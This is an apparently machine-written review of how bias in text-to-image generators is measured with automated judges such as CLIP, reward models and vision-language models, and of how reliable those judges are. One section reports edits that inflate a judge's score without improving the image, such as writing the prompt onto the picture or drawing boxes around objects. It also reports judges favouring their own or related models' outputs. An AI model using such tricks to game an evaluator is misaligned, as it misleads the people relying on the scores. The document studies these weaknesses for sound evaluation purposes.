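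The labels treated as correct for these 469 images come from the prompts, so a judge that correctly labels a man is marked wrong if the prompt asked for a woman. The three multimodal models' race labels matched the prompts for 40% to 48% of these images, whereas they were correct for 71% to 88% of FairFace's photographs. Without human labels for the generated images, there is no way to tell how much of that drop comes from the judges' errors and how much from the generator's.

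A fairer test would let people answer "cannot tell" when they label the images, and would treat that answer as another group in the confusion matrix. The matrix would then show how often the judge abstains on images that people labeled "man", "woman" or "cannot tell".

### From gender to stereotypes

A judge that identifies sex accurately may be much less accurate on other traits. Luo and colleagues had ten annotators from several ethnic backgrounds label 1,000 generated images, then compared six automated judges' labels with theirs. MiniCPM-V-2, a small vision-language model, was 98.2% accurate on sex but only 32.4% accurate on age. CLIP scored 87.2% on sex, 71.4% on race and 37.9% on age. The judge that Luo and colleagues had trained on FairFace photographs scored 100% on sex, 98.6% on race and 95.2% on age.

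Those are excellent results, but a correction would need the hit rate for each racial group, such as South Asian people, and an average for race doesn't give that. Luo and colleagues also write that their judge surpasses human consensus in ambiguous cases. A test that uses human labels as the correct answers can't establish that, because it counts every disagreement with those labels as an error.

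Judging whether an image shows a stereotype is harder than judging whether it shows a man. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *IMPLICIT-Bench* with 1,831 sets of three prompts, where the prompts in each set describe the same scene. The neutral prompt might be "A person sprinting on a track field", while the stereotype prompt specifies a Black person and the anti-stereotype prompt specifies a White person. Qwen-Image generated three images for each prompt.

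Dai and colleagues used judges in two ways. In the first, the judge is given the stereotype and rates how strongly the image reflects it, from 0 to 5. In the second, which they call a blind question, the judge receives two attributes in random order, without being told which is stereotypical, and chooses the one the image shows, or "neither".

To check the 0–5 ratings given by two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, twelve people rated 100 randomly chosen sets of the same images without knowing which prompt had produced which image. Their ratings averaged 3.78 for the stereotype prompts, 3.17 for the neutral prompts and 1.60 for the anti-stereotype prompts. Qwen3-VL's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.76 and Gemma-4's at 0.78, while the average correlation between two human raters was 0.65.

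The two models did about as well as one typical rater, so the results don't show that they judge better than people. An average over twelve raters contains much less individual noise than one person's ratings, which makes it easier to correlate with. If every pair of raters agreed equally well, a correlation of 0.65 between pairs would imply one of about 0.79 between a single rater and the average of the other eleven. The table applies the same calculation to different traits.

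| Traits | Two human raters | One rater and the average of the rest (estimated) | Qwen3-VL and the human average | Gemma-4 and the human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Race, gender, profession, age | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Others | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

For the less visible traits, the models did clearly worse than a typical rater. Disagreement between raters can't explain all of this, since they agreed almost as well on these traits as on the others. The evidence is thin, though, because the last row covers only 24 of the 100 sets. The division into visible and less visible traits also makes the models look a little better on visible traits than they are. IMPLICIT-Bench has two categories of racial stereotype, drawn from different source datasets, and the last row includes the one on which both models correlated with people at only 0.62.

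A model's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings and still be far off on single images. On average, each model's rating differed from the human average by about one point on the 0–5 scale. Qwen3-VL ranked the stereotype and anti-stereotype images in the opposite order to people in 12 of the 100 sets, and Gemma-4 did so in 16. One picture shows a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. The human raters gave it 0.42 for a stereotype about gender, since it shows a woman in a setting associated with men, but both models gave it 4, apparently because of the trophies.

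### Two judges, two default rates

Dai and colleagues used the blind question for their main results, with Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 as judges. The two models' answers were quite different for the same images generated from neutral prompts.

| What the image shows | According to Qwen3-VL | According to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The stereotype | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| The anti-stereotype | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 42.0% | 59.6% |

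The two judges agreed on 77% of the images and chose opposite attributes for only 0.8%. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether an image showed either attribute. With "neither" answers excluded, each judge found the stereotype in 91% of the remaining images. Qwen-Image's tendency to show the stereotype rather than the opposite attribute is therefore well supported, but the proportion of all its images that show the stereotype depends heavily on the judge.

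Human labels could show which judge is closer, but the twelve raters checked only the 0–5 ratings of Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. The study doesn't compare either model's answers to the blind question with human answers, so the correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 don't validate the 52.5%. Neither correlation involves GPT-5.4.

The choice of judge also affects the comparison between explicit requests. Qwen-Image followed stereotypical requests more often than anti-stereotypical ones under both judges, but the size of the gap differed considerably. Under Qwen3-VL, the requested attribute appeared in 72.0% of images for stereotype prompts and 48.1% for anti-stereotype prompts, a difference of 23.9 points. Under GPT-5.4, the figures were 54.1% and 40.5%, a difference of 13.6 points.

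### Can the trait be seen at all?

Some traits may not be visible in a picture. If a judge rarely finds a stereotype about sexual orientation, the generator may rarely produce one, or the images may give no sign of anyone's orientation. Dai and colleagues used two checks to tell these cases apart.

First, they looked at pairs of images made from the stereotype and anti-stereotype prompts with the same random starting point. If the generator can draw both attributes and the judge can recognise them, the judge should often label both images as requested. Second, they checked how often the judge answered "neither" for the neutral images. Frequent "neither" answers suggest the trait is hard to see.

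For gender, the judge labelled both images as requested in 53% of pairs with Qwen3-VL and 44% with GPT-5.4. For sexual orientation, it did so in only 8% and 5%, and it answered "neither" for more than 90% of neutral images. Stereotypes about disability, nationality and socioeconomic status also failed both checks. Across these three types and sexual orientation, the judge labelled both images as requested in at most 12% of pairs, and more than 70% of its answers for neutral images were "neither". Dai and colleagues report the 151 sets for these four types separately and warn that a low rate of stereotypes in them is not evidence of a fair generator.

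Other benchmarks could adopt this useful precaution, but a pair can also fail the first check because the generator is strongly biased. When prompted for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every image the researchers sampled. A mover's gender is easy to see, so failing the first check isn't enough to dismiss a trait as invisible. A more direct test would be to show people real photographs or hand-picked images of both attributes and ask whether they can tell them apart.

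The boundary also depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 answered "neither" for 69% of the neutral images about religion, just under the 70% that all four failing types exceeded. Qwen3-VL answered "neither" for 55% of them.

### How easy images inflate agreement

Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, gave six image generators short descriptions of two people without specifying which of them did what. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi with an app, and one of them is struggling. The generators depicted each situation as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, from prompts in English and Korean. The researchers recorded whether each picture followed the stereotype, reversed it or left it unclear who did what.

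Gemini 3.5 Flash, also tested as a judge, matched the human labels on 69.5% of the images from four proprietary generators and 92.7% of those from two open ones, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL. The second figure is weak evidence for the judge, because the open generators often failed to draw the situation in the prompt, and people labelled 93.6% of their images as neutral. A program that always answered "cannot be determined" would have done slightly better than Gemini on those images.

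The same program would have been right only about 39% of the time on the proprietary generators' images, so Gemini's 69.5% accuracy on those images is better evidence of skill than its 92.7% on the others. Pooling all six generators would raise Gemini's measured accuracy to about 77% without any improvement in the judge.

The judge's performance also depended on the format. On English photographs from the proprietary generators, it matched people 64% of the time on average, while always answering "cannot be determined" would have scored 66%. On English comics, it matched them 75% of the time, while always giving that answer would have scored 17%. One possible reason is that Gemini was instructed to choose "cannot be determined" only if the image gave no visual clue at all, which could lead it to find a stereotype in photographs that people considered neutral.

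Park and colleagues' main finding is that the proprietary generators produced biased images 18.2 points more often in comics than in photographs. A judge that labels too many photographs as stereotyped could shrink or hide this difference. The team considered Gemini too inaccurate for these images and used human labels instead.

### Checking one judge with another

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes check a judge against a second model instead. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, used CLIP to count men and women in images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. They checked CLIP's reliability by comparing it with DeepFace, an open-source face classifier, on 140 people cropped from images generated with prompts such as "a well respected doctor at the hospital".

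CLIP and DeepFace agreed on 84% of the crops, and Lin and colleagues concluded that CLIP was "largely unbiased". But DeepFace labelled only 13 people as women, so labelling everyone as a man would have matched it 91% of the time. When CLIP labelled someone as a woman, DeepFace agreed about a third of the time (a precision of 0.36). The published figures imply that CLIP labelled about 33 people as women, 12 of whom DeepFace also labelled as women. Kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, is about 0.45.

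| | Women | Men | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 13 | 127 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | about 33 | about 107 | 0.53 |

The bias score depends greatly on which model is right, which is unknown because nobody labelled the crops by hand. CLIP may well have been right. On FairFace photographs, Al Sahili and colleagues found that CLIP identified gender correctly 94% of the time and DeepFace 75%. Lin and colleagues had also found CLIP 98% accurate on about 163,000 celebrity photographs with known labels, but that doesn't establish its accuracy on generated images of doctors.

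Closer agreement between the models wouldn't have shown that their ratings were accurate either, since two models can make the same mistake. Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 agreed exactly on the woman with the hunting trophies, but both were far from the human ratings.

A second judge is more useful for finding out whether a result depends on the first. Dai and colleagues tested ways of making Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotypical. One was to have Qwen3-VL rewrite the prompt. Another, called steering, changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the generator, moving them away from the stereotype. Qwen3-VL then scored the results with

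S = 100 × average of [Y × (1 − b/5)],

where b is the 0–5 stereotype rating and Y is 1 if the image still matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Because Qwen3-VL had both rewritten the prompts and scored the images, the researchers had another model, InternVL3, repeat the stereotype ratings for 297 of the prompts. The table gives the change in S, with 95% intervals, when each method is told which stereotype to counter.

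| Method | Scored by Qwen3-VL | Scored by InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | +6.1 (2.4 to 9.7) | −1.9 (−5.6 to 1.6) |
| Steering with the two attributes | +7.5 (4.1 to 10.7) | +1.9 (−1.4 to 4.9) |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | +13.5 (9.7 to 17.8) | −2.5 (−6.0 to 0.9) |

None of the gains was significant under InternVL3. These included the gains from both steering methods, whose text Qwen3-VL had no part in writing, so a bias toward its own rewriting can't fully explain why the gains disappeared.

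InternVL3 is also the weaker judge. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at only 0.46, and it gave the stereotype and anti-stereotype images the same rating in 39% of cases. It rated the original images 1.65 on average, while Qwen3-VL rated them 3.22, so there was less room for improvement under InternVL3. The debiasing methods also made more images stop matching the prompt, and that loss weighs more heavily in S when stereotype ratings are low.

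Stereotype ratings fell under both judges. For rewriting, the average dropped from 3.22 to 2.62 with Qwen3-VL and from 1.65 to 1.42 with InternVL3. The images therefore probably became somewhat less stereotypical, but the judges' scores lead to different conclusions about whether this outweighed the loss of accuracy in following the prompt. Human ratings of the debiased images would be the best way to decide.

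### How reliable are the human labels?

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct, although people disagree too. With the proportions of men, women and unusable images that Lyu and colleagues found, a kappa of 0.86 corresponds to about 93% agreement, so the two labellers must initially have disagreed on roughly 440 of the 6,000 images. Many of those disagreements were probably over whether an image was clear enough to label. Even so, a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy between automated judges is small compared with the disagreement between the labellers, and might change with another pair of labellers.

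The rules for resolving disagreements also affect the standard. Lyu and colleagues classed an image as unusable when the labellers couldn't agree, which can remove people of ambiguous appearance from the data. They had a category for other cases, including a non-binary appearance, but the final shares of men, women and unusable images add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for that category. The remaining images are easier for a judge to classify than the full set of people the generator drew.

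Agreement between people depends on the trait. Dai and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all raters agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.65 for gender stereotypes, 0.60 for race, 0.46 for religion and 0.37 for disability, although the disability figure rests on three sets of images. The raters were student volunteers from the researchers' own group. Dai and colleagues excluded a thirteenth rater whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's. They had set the threshold for exclusion beforehand, which is good practice, but excluding that rater still raised the measured agreement.

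High agreement can also reflect a shared way of looking at the images. In the study of comics and photographs, four of the authors labelled the images, one person per image, and justified this with a kappa of 0.98 on a trial of 390 images. That is strong evidence that they applied the same rules consistently, but weaker evidence that people who hadn't designed the study would see the same stereotypes.

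None of these studies had people label skin tone, so their results can't validate a judge that measures it. Race labels are no substitute, because people of the same race can have very different skin tones.

A practical way to handle disagreement between labellers is to calculate a separate bias score from each person's labels. If one person's labels give 68% men and another's give 72%, the labels provide no basis for correcting a judge that reports 70%, but a judge that reports 60% is outside the human range.

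## Controlled experiments on the judges' own preferences

Comparing a judge with human labels shows how often it is wrong, but not what in the picture caused the errors. If a generator draws female nurses in hospitals and male engineers in offices, the person and the setting change together, so either could cause an error. To separate the two, researchers choose the images and change one thing at a time.

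### What matched images can prove

Researchers can test a judge's own preferences with matched images, which differ, as far as possible, only in who appears in them. They give the judge a set of these images with the same text, such as "a photo of a doctor", and compare the scores. Each image fits the text equally well, so the scores should be about equal. If images of men score higher than images of women over hundreds of sets, the difference comes from the judge, not the generator being tested.

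The weak point of these experiments is matching the images, because nobody can photograph the same person as a member of two races. Researchers usually generate the sets by computer, and the pictures differ in more ways than intended. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, the largest experiment of this kind described here, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge stray differences in earrings, facial hair and background. Facial hair is part of how people perceive gender, so a judge that reacts to it is arguably reacting to gender. But a difference in background, such as a tidier office behind one of the doctors, is a flaw in the experiment.

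Changing the text as well as the person removes some of these flaws. Suppose the images of group A happen to be sharper than those of group B, and the judge adds 0.2 to the score of any sharp image. Group A's lead is then 0.2 too large with the word "honest" and also 0.2 too large with "dishonest", so the error cancels in

[score(A, honest) − score(B, honest)] − [score(A, dishonest) − score(B, dishonest)].

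A link between the word and something in the pictures remains. That something may still be a suit that only group A wears, but it can't be sharpness alone.

### Reward models and the people in the picture

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested reward models, which give an image a single score for quality, human preference or fit to the prompt. Developers use these models to compare generators, filter training images and pick the best of several outputs. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's choices among generated images. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, and VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the text describes. These five date from 2021 to 2024.

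The matched images came from three datasets. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, SocialCounterfactuals shows people in occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and surroundings. The texts had the form "A photo of a [occupation]" or "A photo of a [word] person", where the word, such as "trustworthy", "poor" or "threatening", came from psychological research on stereotypes.

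For each reward model, dataset and text, the researchers fitted the regression

score = β0 + β1 × race + β2 × gender + β3 × (race × gender) + error.

They first rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a β2 of 0.5 means that women score half a standard deviation higher than men. The last coefficient, β3, shows whether the gender gap differs between races. The coefficients should all be close to zero if the score measures only quality and fit.

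Occupations produced the largest gaps, especially on CausalFace. On average across reward models, 27.4 of the 30 texts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. The effect was weaker on SocialCounterfactuals, where the model can also use cues such as a uniform or a workplace. There, words such as "meek", "poor", "thug" and "seductive" also produced some of the largest gaps.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then found that β2 for each occupation correlated with the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. Men tended to score higher for jobs done mostly by men, and women for jobs done mostly by women. If a score relies on the fact that most nurses are women, a generator scores higher for drawing a woman even when the prompt asks only for a nurse. A model might sensibly use that fact, however, to estimate from a face alone how likely someone is to be a nurse. Employment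 figures cannot explain why men also outscored women for a substantial number of jobs done mostly by women, while women did not outscore men for jobs done mostly by men.

For race, the researchers ranked the images within each matched set and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest across datasets and texts, even for negative words such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive words but below Black people for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

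The VQAScore result is more secure than the one for HPS and ImageReward, although its gaps were smaller. That test used the same pictures throughout, so a general difference in image quality can't explain why the order reversed when the tone of the word changed. HPS and ImageReward favoured White people whatever the word, which would also happen if the matched sets showed White people in slightly better pictures. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern appeared in three separately made datasets, but the programs that made the images could have had the same flaw.

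### Optimising images for the score

In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues changed images to raise their reward scores and checked whether the people in them changed too. They used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and makes 100 small adjustments to an image's random starting noise, each in the direction that raises the reward. The person should stay the same if the reward measures only image quality and fit to a prompt that doesn't mention race or gender.

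The researchers needed starting images of varied people. They searched for noise that made a generator draw, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. The search covered 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, and used three fast generators from 2023 and 2024.

After optimisation with HPS, 89.2% of the people first labelled as non-White were labelled White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People first labelled White almost always kept that label. More than 39% of women were relabelled as men with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

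The judge that assigns all these labels is a version of CLIP. It compares each picture with the average CLIP representation of each group's portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender, and picks the closest group. Abdel Magid and colleagues do not report its accuracy on generated images.

The correction formula for judge error shows how much this could matter. The table uses invented error rates for a classifier that recognises every White person but mislabels some fraction of the remaining non-White people as White after optimisation.

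| Reward model | Labelled White after optimisation | True share if 10% are mislabelled | True share if 30% are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 73.4% | 65.9% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 29.1% | 8.9% |

Even if the classifier were poor, most of the effect for HPS and ImageReward would remain, but much of the effect for CLIP could be labelling error. Labelling error could explain most of the HPS and ImageReward effects only if optimisation itself made the labels unreliable, for example by brightening faces until the classifier labelled nearly everyone White.

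Another objection doesn't depend on the labels. The starting images were unusual and took a long search to find, so almost any change to the noise might return the generator to its default, which for many occupations is an image of a White person.

The researchers also ran the optimisation in reverse, lowering the score, which answers much of both objections. Non-White people mostly kept their labels, and with HPS and ImageReward the classifier labelled more people from other groups as Black. If any disturbance to an image produced White people, or if the classifier labelled every altered image as White, the reverse run should have shown the same shift towards White labels. The control is imperfect because lowering the score may darken images, which would affect the labels in the other direction.

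CLIP has several roles in this experiment. One version guided the search for starting images, another assigned the labels, and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP. This overlap can't explain the whole effect, because ImageReward builds on a different model, BLIP, and still showed a large shift, while CLIP as the reward showed the smallest of the three. The direction of the effect for HPS and ImageReward is therefore believable, but the exact percentages are not. Human labels for a few hundred images before and after optimisation would make the percentages much more reliable.

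The same method showed that optimising for PickScore increased sexual content more in pictures of women than in pictures of men. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of the visible person that is bare skin, excluding the face, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. A separate segmentation program measured this proportion, so the unsafe-content classifier alone is unlikely to have produced the difference.

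### Typical but wrong images

A judge may also favour a picture because it shows what people expect to see. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested this by comparing correct but untypical pictures with typical but wrong ones. For the text "An animal stands near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks in the background," the correct picture might show a penguin and two stalks, and the wrong one might show a robin and three stalks. Both birds fit the text, so the only error is the number of stalks.

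They built such pairs for animals, objects and people. For people, they treated Christians, Americans and heterosexual people as the socially privileged groups, and called a picture typical if it paired a privileged group with a positive trait or another group with a negative one. For a text about "an uneducated person", the correct picture might show an American, and the wrong one might show a Nigerian with an extra chalkboard. FLUX.1-schnell generated 31,375 pairs. A vision-language model filtered out the 38% that matched their own descriptions poorly, and the judges scored 1,000 of the rest.

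Roy and colleagues counted a failure whenever the wrong image scored at least as high as the correct one. CLIP failed on 71.6% of pairs and PickScore on 70.2%. VQAScore and GPT-4o failed on more than 45%, and GPT-5 on 24.1%. Five people with experience in machine learning rated 300 images from 1 to 4 for correctness and ranked the correct image higher in every case. The table gives average scores for those images on a scale from 0 to 1, with the correct image's score first.

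| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| VQAScore | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.33 |
| Human raters | 0.89 / 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.84 / 0.40 |

A judge can fail without favouring typical images. One that overlooks the extra bamboo stalk and has no preference between robins and penguins would fail about half the time. The 70% failure rates of CLIP and PickScore are well above that, which suggests a preference. The overall rates for VQAScore and GPT-4o could come from poor counting, although for people, VQAScore does score the wrong picture higher on average.

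GPT-5's failures are mostly ties. When it failed on animals and objects, the wrong image outscored the correct one by an average of 0.000, so it gave both the same score. For people, the average lead was only 0.048. This suggests that GPT-5 sometimes misses an error but hardly ever ranks a typical wrong image above an untypical correct one. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so the strong result for CLIP is little evidence about the best judges now available, although many bias studies still use CLIP.

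The pictures of people are also the least convincing in the benchmark. Human raters gave the "correct" ones only 0.50 on average, compared with 0.89 for animals. Roy and colleagues attribute this to caution about sensitive subjects. The scores may also be low because a picture can't clearly show that someone is uneducated.

To distinguish a preference for typical pictures from missed errors, the experiment would also need the opposite pairs, in which the robin appears with the right number of stalks and the penguin with the wrong number. Those pairs would also give a fairer test of ProtoScore, a judge that Roy and colleagues trained on 10,000 of their own pairs and that failed on 31.6%. The untypical picture is always the correct one in its training data, so ProtoScore could have learned to favour untypical pictures.

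### Changing the picture without changing its subject

Digital editing lets a researcher change one property of an image and keep everything else, so the two versions match almost perfectly. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 500 images from DALL-E 3, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. Nine vision-language models scored how well each image followed its prompt, before and after edits that did not make it follow the prompt any better. The edits included brightening the image, adding a black border, drawing boxes around objects and writing the prompt across the picture.

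The next table gives the lowest and highest change in a judge's average score over the five kinds of image.

| Judge | Prompt written on the image | Brightness raised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0% to +7.0% | −0.1% to +6.4% |
| GPT-4o | +7.5% to +44.1% | −2.2% to +13.7% |
| o3 | +1.6% to +12.7% | −1.3% to +5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +5.8% to +12.6% | 0.0% to +4.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39.1% to +109.6% | +0.4% to +15.8% |

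Writing the prompt on the image raised every judge's score for every kind of image. Drawing boxes around objects had an even larger effect on GPT-4o, whose average score for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05. The evidence for the other edits is more mixed. Hwang and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it raised a judge's average score at all. By that standard, edits succeeded in 22 of 34 combinations of edit and image type (65%) for GPT-4o-mini and 23 of 34 (68%) for GPT-4o, but about 17 would rise by chance.

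One edit applied a beauty filter that smoothed and brightened faces in the 100 pictures of people. Hwang and colleagues report that some judges, mostly open ones, markedly preferred the filtered faces. But five of the nine judges scored the filtered pictures higher and four scored them lower, with changes between −8.3% and +3.8%, so the figures don't show a general preference.

The edits also affected direct comparisons between two images. The researchers generated a second set of images from the same prompts and asked GPT-4.1-mini which image in each pair fitted better. In four of the five image types, the original set won no more often than the new one before editing, but won more often after it. Warning the judge to ignore superficial changes made almost no difference. The black border raised scores by 10.4% without the warning and 10.1% with it. Describing the specific edit to the judge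 reduced the increase to 5.6%, but people can only describe distortions they already know about.

Hwang and colleagues didn't compare demographic groups, but their results matter for bias scores if a generator treats the groups differently in these respects, for example by lighting one group more brightly or writing "Doctor" on more of the men's coats. The lighting or lettering could then cause a judge to report a difference in how well the generator depicts men and women.

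### Scenery in the bias score

People of different genders tend to appear in different surroundings, in photographs as well as in generated images. If a judge reacts to the surroundings, its measured gender bias may be partly a reaction to scenery. For a judge that answers yes or no,

P(yes | women) = sum over scenes of P(yes | women, scene) × P(scene | women),

and the same holds for men. Take a judge that ignores gender completely and answers yes to "Could this person be a nurse?" for 60% of indoor pictures and 20% of outdoor ones. If 70% of the women and 40% of the men are indoors, it answers yes for 48% of the women and 36% of the men. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the scenes. Scene-dependent errors in reading gender, which can exaggerate a stereotype as in the earlier example of nurses and engineers, have the same source.

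Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues measured this effect in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) using four widely used collections of photographs. They first trained simple classifiers to guess a person's gender without seeing the person. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were 71% to 81% accurate, and those given only the background were 58% to 66% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy from brightness alone was close to chance in three of the four collections.

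They then hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, or shifted the colours or brightness. In a check on 200 strongly altered images, people recognised the same gender as before at least 99.5% of the time. Finally, they asked vision-language models questions about personality, skills and jobs, such as "Is this person selfish?", and measured bias as the share of yes answers for men minus the share for women. The raw values in the table come from the *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*.

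| Model and photographs | Change to the images | Gap before | Gap after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | background slightly blurred | −1.13 points | −3.01 points | 166% |
| LLaVA-1.5, FACET | 30% of objects hidden | −1.62 | −0.73 | 55% |
| InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 10% of objects hidden | 0.83 | 0.42 | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects hidden | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |
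| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | 10% of objects hidden | 3.82 | 3.88 | 2% |

Some relative changes exceed 100% because the original gaps were small, and the largest change in the table is less than two percentage points. Still, those small gaps are the benchmark's result, and the scenery can substantially increase or decrease them. Hiding objects halved the gap for InternVL-2.5, while blurring the background nearly tripled it for LLaVA-OneVision, so the original backgrounds had apparently hidden part of that model's gap.

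Hirota and colleagues measured bias in versions of CLIP by the gender balance of the 1,000 images that best matched a neutral phrase. Slightly blurring the background raised one version's bias score on the PHASE photographs from 0.180 to 0.250, an increase of about 39%, although they list it as 43%. The more common gender's share of the 1,000 images rose from roughly 60% to 64%.

The rankings also changed. Among the five generative models compared on FACET, Qwen2-VL was the least biased on the original photographs but the second most biased after the researchers hid more objects. Its original gap of 0.65 points was only slightly smaller than the next two models' gaps of 0.68 and 0.72, and it nearly doubled to 1.20.

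Hirota and colleagues argue that features correlated with gender distort the score most. As evidence, they note that changing the lighting, which reveals little about gender, had little effect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they shifted brightness by at most 30 units out of 255, and blurring a background is a much larger change. The correlation between how well a feature reveals gender and how much it moves the score was also modest, at 0.31 for generative models and 0.54 for CLIP.

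They doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such features and recommend reporting the score's sensitivity next to the score. They also suggest a combined figure,

β = bias × (1 + α × Δ),

where Δ is the relative change under altered images and α sets how much stability counts. Since Δ is the absolute change divided by the bias, β is simply the bias plus α times the absolute change. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. The combined figure agrees only if α is above 2, so the ranking depends on a number that the evaluator chooses. Reporting the bias and the absolute change separately avoids that choice, and also avoids the huge values of Δ that occur when the bias is close to zero.

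The experiment tested the models' own answers about real photographs, not their scores for a generator. But bias evaluators use the same kinds of models as judges, and they could run the same check on generated images by hiding objects or blurring backgrounds and seeing whether the bias score changes.

### When judge and generator have a common origin

Many judges and generators were trained on similar collections of web images, and some share components, which can bias the judge's scores in either direction. If both models associate nurses with women, the judge may classify an ambiguous nurse as a woman and overstate the generator's imbalance. A judge that rates stereotypes may instead treat a stereotyped picture as normal and understate the problem.

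The best evidence that judges and generators share associations comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The researchers used automated models to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in it, then counted how often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the collection. CLIP, a common judge, and Stable Diffusion, a common generator, thus learned similar associations from the same data. This doesn't establish that CLIP makes more mistakes on Stable Diffusion's images than on an unrelated generator's.

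Studies of text come closer to that question. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 photographs, then score one another's captions and their own. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how highly the judges as a group rated each writer, they found that all 12 models scored their own captions higher than the other judges did. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges marked the caption down, but Gemini gave it full marks, perhaps because it misread the photograph the same way both times.

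Related models also tended to favour one another. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to two successors. Both build on earlier training material from the same family, and one also reuses the component that passes image information to the language model. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, and there is no published link between them. Combining five judges reduced the preference considerably while keeping agreement with human ratings about the same.

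Evidence from text-only answers is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, compared judges with human labels and six unrelated judges, and found an excess preference for related generators in most pairs. One Llama generator gained 5.2 points on average (95% interval 2.6 to 7.8). *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no extra preference for a model's own writing, and cites earlier work in which only about half of reported cases of self-preference held up under a stricter test.

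These results concern language models judging their own sentences, so they don't transfer directly to judging an image generator's pictures. The closest case in image bias is IMPLICIT-Bench, where improvements in Qwen-Image's pictures disappeared when the judge was InternVL3 instead of Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL may have favored pictures from a related model, but InternVL3's weaker ratings could also explain the difference. Roy and colleagues' benchmark has a similar overlap. A Qwen model filtered the images, and ProtoScore is that same model after further training, so the test may be missing pairs that confused the original model.

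A direct test would have several judges label images from several generators, some related to the judges and some not, and compare each judge's labels with human labels. If common origins matter, a judge's errors should be larger, or lean more towards the stereotype, on images from related generators. Until such a test is done, using an unrelated judge is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies may still have learned the same associations from the same web pages.

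## How the choice of images and prompts changes the result

A bias score can mislead even if the judge labels every image correctly, because the score reflects only the images that the researchers generated and kept.

### Chance in a small set of images

Take the 20 images of lawyers again, 14 of them men, and suppose that all the labels are right. Another 20 images from the same prompt would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

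[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 14 men in 20 images, it runs from 48% to 85%. The generator may therefore draw men and women equally often, or it may draw nearly six men for every woman. With 140 men in 200 images, the interval would be 63% to 76%.

Getting 20 men in 20 images is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the confidence interval for the share of men still reaches down to 84%. A generator that shows 10% of lawyers as women would produce 20 men in a row about one time in eight.

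Chance also inflates the absolute gap, as it did for CLIP-Prob, because gaps are never negative and so can't cancel over many prompts.

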